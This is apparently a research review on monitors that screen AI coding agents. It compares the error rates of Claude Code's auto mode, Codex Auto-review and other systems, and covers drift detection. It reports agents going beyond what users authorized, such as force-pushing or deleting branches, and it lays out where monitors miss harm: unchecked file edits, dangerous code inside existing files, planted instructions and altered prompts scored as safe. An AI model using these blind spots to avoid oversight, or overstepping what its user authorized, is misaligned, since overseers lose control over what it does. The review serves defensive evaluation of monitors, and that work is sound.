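A coding agent's monitor reads model-written code, but the main vulnerability datasets consist almost entirely of human-written code. As of September 2026, nobody seems to have published both the false positive and false negative rates for a detector trained on human-written code and tested on model-written code, or for one trained on an older model's code and tested on a newer model's. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) lists the first case as an open question. It cites Ding and colleagues for the concern that detectors may not generalize to model-written code, but their dataset, PrimeVul, contains only human-written functions.

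*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes model-written code as more uniform and repetitive, and finds that it more often contains certain high-risk flaws, such as passwords written directly into the program. These differences are reasons to expect a shift in both the style of the code and the mix of vulnerabilities, but they don't show which error rate would rise. Uniform code might make flaws easier to spot, or it might look so tidy that a detector gives it low scores.

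The BenchVul results are relevant to the question but don't answer it. Where real examples were scarce, Li and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write vulnerable functions and their fixes, so the benchmark mixes human-written and model-written code. Adding functions generated by the same procedure to TitanVul raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 76.7% to 87.4%. Some of this gain may come from the detector learning how Claude writes such examples, and it is weak evidence of how well the detector would find vulnerabilities that a model introduces by accident during ordinary work.

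The LLMVul dataset could support a better test. Farhad and Dass searched public projects for commits that named an AI tool and collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from them, with the date and tool for each. Researchers could use the dates to compare earlier and later models. But 66% of the functions come from commits that named Claude Code, and 29% come from a single project, so an average over the whole dataset would mostly reflect that tool and that project.

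Its labels are a more serious problem. A function counts as vulnerable if at least two of three automatic tools flag it, and as safe if none does. All three tools mainly search for known dangerous patterns, so a learned detector that found a subtler flaw would appear to have raised a false alarm. Farhad and Dass checked 100 functions by hand, but all had been labelled vulnerable, so the check could not reveal vulnerabilities the tools missed. In another study they cite, six such tools together found fewer than one in ten proven vulnerabilities in model-written code.

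An operator could learn more by testing the detector on the company's own code. The operator would run it on functions written by people and by the agent in the same projects and months, without changing the detector or its threshold. Reviewers would then label a random sample of both groups without knowing who wrote each function. The sample should include functions that the detector didn't flag, because otherwise the operator couldn't estimate the miss rate.

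### False alarms on legitimate security work

Security professionals write code that looks like an attack because testing a defence often means attacking it. Evidence on how often AI companies' monitors block this work is mostly anecdotal. SC Media describes complaints about the classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Opus 4.7, including complaints that it blocked cybersecurity teaching materials. Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports of wrongly flagged content in April 2026. These reports can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate because many affected users would not file one and the number of legitimate requests is unknown.

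Google's tests of probes for cyberattack requests come closer to measuring false alarms. Kramár and colleagues' probes flagged harmless conversations about security far more often than ordinary prompts. But that test may have been very small, and the probes read users' prompts, not the code a model wrote in reply.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem by finding out who the user is. According to ITPro, the company invited professionals who do vulnerability research or authorized attacks to join a Cyber Verification Program. This can help even if the classifier stays the same, because a script that tests for weaknesses is much less likely to be harmful when a verified tester requests it, so the operator can justify a higher threshold for that group. The exemption also has to reach the monitor, and SC Media reports that some users said Claude failed to recognize their approved exemptions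 when they used it through the API.

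## Monitors that approve or block a coding agent's actions

A monitor that approves an agent's commands has to judge each one before it runs, and its mistakes take effect at once. If it wrongly approves a deletion, for example, the files are lost. It also has to determine whether the user agreed to the action, which a monitor reading code can mostly ignore. Deleting a project branch is routine if the user asked for it but destructive if the agent does it unprompted.

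The best-documented example is auto mode, the monitor that Anthropic built for Claude Code. Before auto mode, users either approved commands by hand or turned off the prompts. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), from version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan.

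### Which actions reach the monitor

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and whatever the user's settings allow. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder. The software allows actions in both tiers without checking them. Anthropic's reason for not checking edits is that users can review them through version control. The monitor checks the third tier, which contains everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

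User settings could easily bypass this arrangement. Many users had told Claude Code to allow any command that starts with `python`, and a Python command can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it runs but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

An agent can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own session. In that session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task always looks authorized. The monitor therefore checks the instruction at delegation, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. It checks the subagent's actions again at the end, but a flag then only adds a warning to the results.

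### How the monitor decides

In March 2026 the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written policy. The default policy has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security settings and skipping reviews on shared systems. The model checks each action against these rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for.

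The policy treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The policy would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

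The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic also tested other combinations. Adding the agent's commentary and the tools' results made the monitor perform worse on Anthropic's collection of real dangerous actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions users had plainly requested. The chosen design omits the tools' results, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

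The quick first check produces a single yes-or-no token. The slower second check runs the same model on the same input except for the last instruction, so it can reuse most of the computation from the first. After a final block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The first has 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal use of Claude Code. The second has 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The third has 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

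| | False-alarm rate, real calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms but can't catch actions the first stage missed. It cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

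A miss rate of 17% is 9 of the 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of actions (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the monitor should read, so they are not a held-out test. The actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

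The false-alarm rate comes from a much larger sample, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, but the whole sample comes from the staff of one AI company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless, or say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which the monitor never checks. If half the calls were reads or edits of this kind, the false-alarm rate on the calls the monitor did check would be 0.8%.

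The monitor missed the real actions three times as often as the artificial attempts, so a developer who had tested it only on the artificial attempts would have underestimated its miss rate. The two sets also contain different kinds of harm, so the gap isn't due only to whether the examples were artificial or real.

### Recognizing danger and misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one example, the user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project). The agent then force-pushed, which overwrites the history of a branch, and the monitor accepted the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the monitor treated that as approval for the new one.

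More examples of dangerous commands would not help much, because the same force-push can be harmful in one session and what the user wanted in another. Stricter instructions would block more of the harmful pushes but also more of the wanted ones. Anthropic reports that it tried rewording the prompt and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A developer can test this kind of judgment by holding the situation fixed and varying the action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) does this for five systems that control agents' tool calls, including auto mode. In one task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. At each step, the researchers test the monitor on calls that the agent never made, such as redirecting a different payment to a stranger's account, which uses the same tool as the correct call but with different arguments. They report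 two scores: the share of unneeded calls that the monitor would allow, weighted by potential harm, and the share of necessary calls that it allows. This avoids giving a monitor credit for harm that the agent never attempted. The first score changed when the researchers repeated the same questions, so a single run is not enough. The tasks come from a benchmark for general office and banking agents, so the results provide little evidence about shell commands.

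### Ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on instructions that left room for such mistakes. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four routine tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The prompts always make the user's aim clear but may not specify which items the agent should touch or how far it may go. In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 253 actions that changed something in response to these prompts.

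The monitor missed 81.0% of the harmful actions. The total counts appear in a summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, and together with the percentages that Ji and colleagues report they give the full breakdown:

| | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the monitor | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project file edits, unchecked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
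| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The table helps separate the possible causes of the gap between 17% and 81%. File edits that bypass the monitor explain a small part of it. If the monitor had checked those edits and missed the same share as it did elsewhere, the overall miss rate would have been 70.3%, so the bypass adds about 11 points. The bypass also lowers the overall false-alarm rate, because the monitor can't wrongly flag edits it doesn't check.

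The bypass mattered most when agents removed old build files, where the miss rate was 92.9%. The command-line tool for the job was often unavailable, so agents edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. A missing tool is probably more common in a test environment than in a working company. But the result undermines the assumption that edits inside a project are low-risk, since changing a file can have the same effect as running a command.

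Labelling errors could explain some of the remaining gap. Claude Opus judged which actions were harmful, with human checks, and reasonable people can disagree about how much a vague instruction permits. But labelling errors can't plausibly explain most of the gap. For a monitor with the March error rates to produce these results, about 59 of the 91 "harmful" labels and 26 of the 69 "harmless" ones would have to be wrong, which is more than half of all the labels.

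Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the shift to ambiguous tasks. On these tasks, the monitor blocked 30% of the harmful actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, so a block did not indicate whether the user had authorized the action. Making the monitor stricter or more lenient would not help, because the problem is in how it ranks actions.

The monitor responded to how alarming an action looked. Its miss rate fell from 94.4% for actions on a single object to 77.6% for actions that affected many, and its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones. This fits Anthropic's account of a monitor that recognizes dangerous actions but misjudges whether the user consented to them.

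Ji and colleagues say their results reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's. The arithmetic supports this claim for false alarms. If 1% of the harmless calls at Anthropic resembled those in AmPermBench, they would add 0.3 points to the overall false-alarm rate, so a monitor could fail badly on them and still have an overall rate of 0.4%. Companies whose engineers give agents short, vague instructions about shared systems should expect worse results than the March figures. How much worse depends on how often engineers give such instructions, which AmPermBench wasn't designed to measure.

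### Harm inside code that the monitor doesn't read

Sometimes the user's request and the agent's command are both clear, but whether the command is harmful depends on a file it uses. The command `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under `clean`, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. If the agent wrote the Makefile during the session, Claude Code's monitor can read its contents in the transcript. If the file already existed, the monitor receives only the command, even when the agent has just read the file, because it doesn't receive tool results.

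To test monitors of coding agents, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each with a harmless task that uses the same request and command. They also built a monitor, CAPER, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the previous state.

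The table compares auto mode with several versions of CAPER's language model. "Harmful outcomes" is the share of dangerous tasks that ended in damage. This share depends on the agent as well as the monitor.

| Monitor | Harmful outcomes | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Model reading only the command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Model reading the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
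| Same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Same, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model was given more of the conversation, it prevented more damage but also blocked more of the harmless twins. The extra context didn't help it tell harmful commands from their harmless twins, because the difference was in code it hadn't seen. Asking the model to predict a command's effects from the command and the files it refers to prevented still more damage but left false alarms unchanged. False alarms almost disappeared only when the model could read what the command had done.

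For the auto mode row, Wu and colleagues ran the official software but used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor's model, so the row doesn't measure Anthropic's product. They also designed the benchmark and the winning system, and ran each task only once. But when they replaced Claude Code's built-in monitor with CAPER and kept the same two models, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, so a difference between language models can't explain the drop.

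On another benchmark, which has 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with CAPER inside Claude Code. CAPER's advantage is smaller there, perhaps because the text of a command more often reveals the danger.

Running commands before deciding whether to approve them has limits. Restoring the workspace can't recall an email or a file sent to another server, so the test runs must happen without a network connection. A program can also behave differently when it runs again after approval. The delay was modest, with a median of about 3 seconds per decision, nearly all of it from the language model.

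### Human approval as a comparison

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that even a monitor with a high miss rate is an improvement for most users, because their alternative is worse. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

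Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

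| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human check to auto mode would have caught only 6 more commands in this study. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

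The result is good evidence that people who see many prompts stop reading them, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own systems, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous and unrelated to anything the tester had asked for, so the test measured the ability to recognize danger, which the monitor was already good at. It did not cover the harder question of whether the user had consented to an action. Auto mode's miss rate was therefore lower, at 11%, than the 17% it had on real overeager actions.

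The study also provides no comparison of false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused. Each session contained one planted command, so someone who refused every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates could differ because the safety systems flag the two groups for different reasons. Users also choose the mode themselves, and some avoid auto mode for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto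 who goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

### Fewer misses after hardening

Between March and August, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information. For example, it now checks whether a push goes to a public or private destination, and checks for unsaved changes before a command that would discard them.

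On the attacks Apollo had held out, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no separate rate for the held-out attacks, but if the old version had missed 12% of them too, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. But these attacks came from the same company and project as the others, and Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

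The August article doesn't give a new false-alarm rate. The 0.4% from March describes the monitor before these changes, so their effect on harmless work is unknown. More information could well have reduced both kinds of error, as it did for Wu and colleagues. But Anthropic also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the monitor must block even if the user asks for them, and such a rule can only increase the number of blocked actions.

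The closest thing to a newer figure comes from Gusto, where about 10% of session records since mid-May contained at least one block. Both of Anthropic's August articles present this as a sign that the monitor works without interfering with work. The figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms, so it can't support that conclusion. If false alarms occurred independently at the March rate, they alone would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions with only 26 checked actions.

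### A classifier trained on the wrong kind of text

Auto mode uses a general language model, which is slow and fairly expensive. A small classifier would be cheaper, but it needs training examples, and labelled agent actions are scarce. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system, Parallax, that checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, then a small classifier, and then a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) for uncertain cases. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model. It was fine-tuned on the nearest available substitute for labelled actions, about 16,000 texts labelled as planted instructions or safe, and was right on 98.8% of the held-out texts from the same dataset.

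Fokou then tested the complete system on 50 ordinary actions, such as writing files, installing packages and sending emails. The system blocked 18 of them (36%) when the classifier checked every type of action. The classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, and the language model caused the other 4. Fokou attributes the classifier's 14 to a mismatch between training and use. The classifier was trained to recognize planted instructions in text, and its training data did not include the contents of an agent's file writes or web requests.

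Raising the threshold would not have fixed this. The system blocks an action if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.85, and these 14 harmless actions had a confidence of 1.00. Fokou instead sent seven types of action straight to the language model, skipping the classifier. The system then blocked none of the 50 ordinary actions. It blocked 277 of the 280 harmful ones (98.9%), whereas it had blocked all 280 before the change.

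These last figures are probably too favourable. With no false alarms in 50 harmless actions, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%. The language model's 4 false alarms involved shell commands, which both versions route the same way, so they disappeared in the second test by chance and could return. Fokou had added rules to close gaps found in earlier tests, so the 280 attacks are not a held-out set. The 14 false alarms are harder to dismiss, because nothing in the classifier's own test results suggested they would occur.

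### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review, but relies more on a sandbox. In this restricted environment, the agent can edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. It has to ask permission for anything else, and Auto-review answers in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and the tools' results, and can look things up without changing anything. Anthropic withholds the agent's updates and the tools' results from its monitor. This extra context could help with cases like "job abc123", but it also exposes the reviewer to hostile text in files and web pages.

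*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for the error rates of the first version of auto-review, which used GPT-5.4.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, approved by users | 99.1% approved |
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Artificial planted instructions, three most serious kinds | 99.3% denied |
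| Same, all kinds | 90.2% denied |
| MonitoringBench (hard) | 96.1% of sessions with at least one denial |

The first row is the closest to a false-alarm rate. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those denials may have been correct, since people readily approve prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower. Trębacz and colleagues also give an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those that stay inside the sandbox. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and Auto-review denies 7 of the other 720, which is about 1% of the requests and 0.07% of all actions. Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the two products send different actions to their monitors.

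The detection rates come from artificial examples, and Anthropic's monitor missed three times as many real overeager actions as artificial attempts at data theft. The MonitoringBench result also counts a session as caught if Auto-review would deny any action in it. If Auto-review denied each harmful action with a probability of only 28%, independently of the others, it would still catch 96% of sessions containing ten harmful actions.

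In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents against planted instructions with and without monitors, running 72 scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time without a monitor and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the monitor stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% did without a monitor, so the results are strong evidence of the models' own resistance and almost no evidence of auto mode's effectiveness. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

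Auto-review has the same gap in coverage as auto mode, since it never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens within the workspace. Operators can also reduce false alarms by changing the sandbox boundary instead of the monitor. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises allowing the folders and specific commands that the agent needs without review. It warns against broad permissions, such as allowing any command that begins with `python`. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had set that rule.

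## Detecting drift in use and recalibrating

The operator of a deployed monitor can count the items it flags, but not the harmful ones among the items it lets through. The share of items flagged is

share flagged = πd + (1 − π)f

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The monitor in "Setting the threshold" that screens one million items a day, 100 of them harmful, flags 83 harmful items and about 4,000 harmless ones. The share flagged is therefore almost the same as its false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If the false-alarm rate doubles, the reviewers' queue nearly doubles too, and they will notice on the first day. If the detection rate falls to zero, the queue shrinks by 83 items. A count of this size has a standard deviation of about 64 by chance alone, so a monitor that had stopped detecting anything would look normal.

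Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give the same reason for not relying on a classifier's block rate. Harmful traffic that the classifier misses looks like ordinary passed traffic and doesn't change the number of blocks.

### What it costs to measure misses

To estimate a miss rate m to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / E²

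harmful items. For a miss rate of 17% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 54. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 540,000 randomly chosen items to find that many. One person reading 160 items a day would need 3,375 working days. If the true miss rate were 50%, the same margin would take 96 harmful items, or 960,000 reviews.

The false-alarm rate takes much less work to measure. Suppose reviewers read 400 of the 4,083 flagged items and find that 392 are harmless. The false-alarm rate is then about 98% of the share of items flagged, or 0.40%, with a 95% interval of about 0.39% to 0.41%.

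A smaller random sample of the unflagged items can contain no misses, which would lead reviewers to estimate the miss rate as zero. The monitor misses 17 items a day, or about 1 in 59,000 of those it lets through. If reviewers read a random 59,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that they find no misses. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes this problem for rare false positives, and instead samples more heavily from the items most likely to be errors.

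### Sampling by score

Missed items probably score higher than most harmless ones, even though they fall below the threshold. The operator can therefore divide the unflagged items into bands by score, review a larger share of the high bands, and correct for the unequal sampling afterwards:

estimated misses = Σⱼ Nⱼ × (misses found in band j / items reviewed in band j)

where Nⱼ is the number of items in band j. Suppose that over ten days the monitor lets through about 9.96 million items, 170 of them harmful, and that reviewers have time to read 10,000.

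| Unflagged items | Number | Harmful | Reviewed | Misses reviewers can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 highest scores | 100,000 | 130 | 6,000 | 7.8 |
| All others | 9.86 million | 40 | 4,000 | 0.02 |
| Random sample of all, for comparison | 9.96 million | 170 | 10,000 | 0.17 |

If the reviewers find eight misses in the top band, the estimated total for that band is 133 misses, with a 95% interval of about 58 to 263. A random sample of the same size would most likely have contained no misses.

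The lower-scoring traffic is still a problem, because finding no misses in a sample of 4,000 items is consistent with up to 0.075% of that traffic being harmful, or about 7,400 items. These could easily include a new kind of harm that the monitor doesn't recognize. Sampling by score therefore gives a good estimate of the near misses but provides little information about unfamiliar harm with low scores.

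An operator can reduce this weakness by forming the bands without the monitor's own score, for example with a different model or an anomaly detector. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using a classifier to sort the comments a platform left visible into bands, then having people review a sample from each. A poor sorting classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people assign the labels.

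Measured gains from this kind of sampling vary. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about topics such as wages in the notes of Australia's central bank. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands gave an estimated detection rate with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also choose likely errors more often within each band, then divide each error found by its relative chance of selection. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, this made 100 labels about as informative as 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, 50 labels were about as informative as 80 random ones. On another digits dataset, favouring likely errors without bands worked better.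 The error rates in these experiments ranged from 0.44% to 19%, while the monitor here misses 0.0017% of what it lets through, so the gains may not carry over.

### When people review only flagged items

Many companies have labels only for the items their monitor flagged. Such data contain no misses, so the detection rate calculated from them is always 100%.

This also biases the comparison between an old monitor and its replacement. Suppose each catches 83 of the day's 100 harmful items, with 70 caught by both. If the labels come only from the old monitor's flags, the old monitor appears to catch 83 out of 83, and the new one 70 out of 83, or 84%. The 13 harmful items that only the new monitor caught have no labels, so they are left out of the comparison or, if the company treats unlabelled items as harmless, counted as false alarms.

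Retraining on these labels has a similar problem, because the new examples would teach the monitor which alarms were false but would include none of the harm it had missed. Reviewers would see fewer false alarms after each round, while the monitor could be getting worse at detecting harm that resembles those false alarms.

The operator can avoid this by sending some unflagged items to reviewers and recording each item's chance of selection. If reviewers read every flagged item and 1 in 1,000 unflagged items, each miss they find among the unflagged items counts as 1,000 misses. Finding one miss therefore changes the estimate a lot, which is another reason to sample high-scoring items more heavily.

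### Testing for a change in scores

Because labels are slow and expensive, many drift detectors look only at the monitor's scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a recent window of scores with a reference set from a period when the monitor worked well. Its statistic is

D = maxₛ |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 70% of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.25. For two samples of 100 from the same source, D exceeds about 0.19 only 5% of the time.

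In a sliding window, each new score replaces the oldest one, and the operator repeats the test after every item. Repeated testing makes false alarms far more likely, so the usual cutoff for the test statistic D at the 5% level is too low. The operator can set a better cutoff by running the detector on many streams without any change, recording the largest D in each, and choosing a value that few of these maximums exceed.

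The KS test can't detect a change in rare harm. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, no change confined to those items can move the test statistic D by more than 0.0001. Detecting a difference that small would take about 180 million items, even with a perfect reference. A window of 100 items usually contains no harmful ones.

### Leong's study of drift detection

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) is the most detailed test of this method on guard models. It covers four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each combination, for 800 runs. Each run starts with 500 harmless prompts and then switches to 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. Leong paired every run with a stream of 500 harmless prompts that never changed.

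A run counted as a validated detection if the detector raised an alarm after the switch and stayed silent on the paired stream. This happened in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. The detector eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 failed because of false drift alarms, either before the switch or on the unchanged stream. The mean delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

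The averages hide large differences between classifiers. The delays below combine both window sizes, and the last column gives the share of unchanged streams with a false drift alarm.

| Classifier | Delay, paraphrases | Delay, mixed languages | Delay, public jailbreaks | False drift alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 items | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
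| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

These false drift alarm rates are per 500 items. A service that handles one million items a day processes 2,000 times that many, so a 2% rate would mean about 40 false drift alarms daily. A busy service therefore needs a higher cutoff, calibrated over a much longer period, and will detect real changes more slowly.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also increase false drift alarms. Leong set the cutoff for DeBERTa on harmless prompts from one source, then tested it on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the cutoff on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Real traffic could be harder to handle, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. Only 2% of the remaining prompts were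 code, so the experiment is weak evidence about monitors for coding agents.

The study's main limitation is that it measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Nearly all the prompts before the switch were harmless, and nearly all those after it were harmful. A perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm by correctly giving the new prompts high scores. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the operator cannot tell from it whether the monitor has become less accurate.

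Conversely, a drift detector can overlook the misses that matter most to an operator, which are the ones that leave the monitor's scores unchanged. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts that had been altered until DeBERTa classified them as safe. Apart from a few that the software cut short, they scored about 0.01, the same as harmless prompts, and the drift detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. So few prompts would have been hard to detect anyway, but the detector raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs on Llama Guard, which gave most of the same prompts high scores.

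Gradual or partial changes are harder to detect than a complete switch. When Leong mixed a constant share of shifted prompts into harmless traffic, the KS test needed a share of 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of runs. A method called CUSUM adds up small deviations over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

where zₜ is how far the latest score lies above its expected value, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. In a simulation, it detected a share of only 4%, after about 930 items. Its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because two versions of the same experiment disagreed. In one, it raised a false drift alarm on every stream, and in the other its false alarms barely increased. Even 4% is 400 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

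### Estimating correctness without labels

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate whether each of the monitor's decisions is correct. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) developed this for services whose privacy rules forbid staff from reading users' messages. The second model learns from labeled public datasets. From a text and the monitor's decision, it estimates the probability that the decision is correct.

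They tested it on three guard models and 13 datasets, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt:

| Guard model | Guard model's accuracy | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's judgments of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1-2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% |

These gains are less surprising than they look because, with only two labels, deciding whether "safe" is correct is the same as deciding whether the text is safe. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a better classifier, and an operator who could afford to run it on every item could use it as the monitor. The cheaper versions are more relevant to continuous use. Phi-4, a smaller model that Faulkner and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, improved on the three guard models' accuracy by 7 to 15 points.

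The smaller models' estimates were useful for ranking decisions but not for measuring accuracy. In the best of 15 combinations, stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct decisions by an average of about 21 percentage points (a calibration error of 0.206). Averaging over all traffic can cancel out some of these errors, but nobody can know how many without labels. An operator couldn't rely on such an estimate to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. Faulkner and colleagues also conclude that the method is better for ranking than for estimating overall accuracy.

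The ranking can still help choose which items get expensive checks. For each guard model, the best ranking picked out a group of 24% to 36% of decisions in which at most 10% were wrong. The remaining decisions could go to a stronger model, or to reviewers where privacy rules allow it. The estimates can also define the bands for an audit sample, which would help find misses that the monitor itself scored low. Stronger privacy protection reduced the benefit. When the second model received only a noisy string of bits derived from each text, it could pick out fewer than 2% of decisions at the same error level for two of the guard models.

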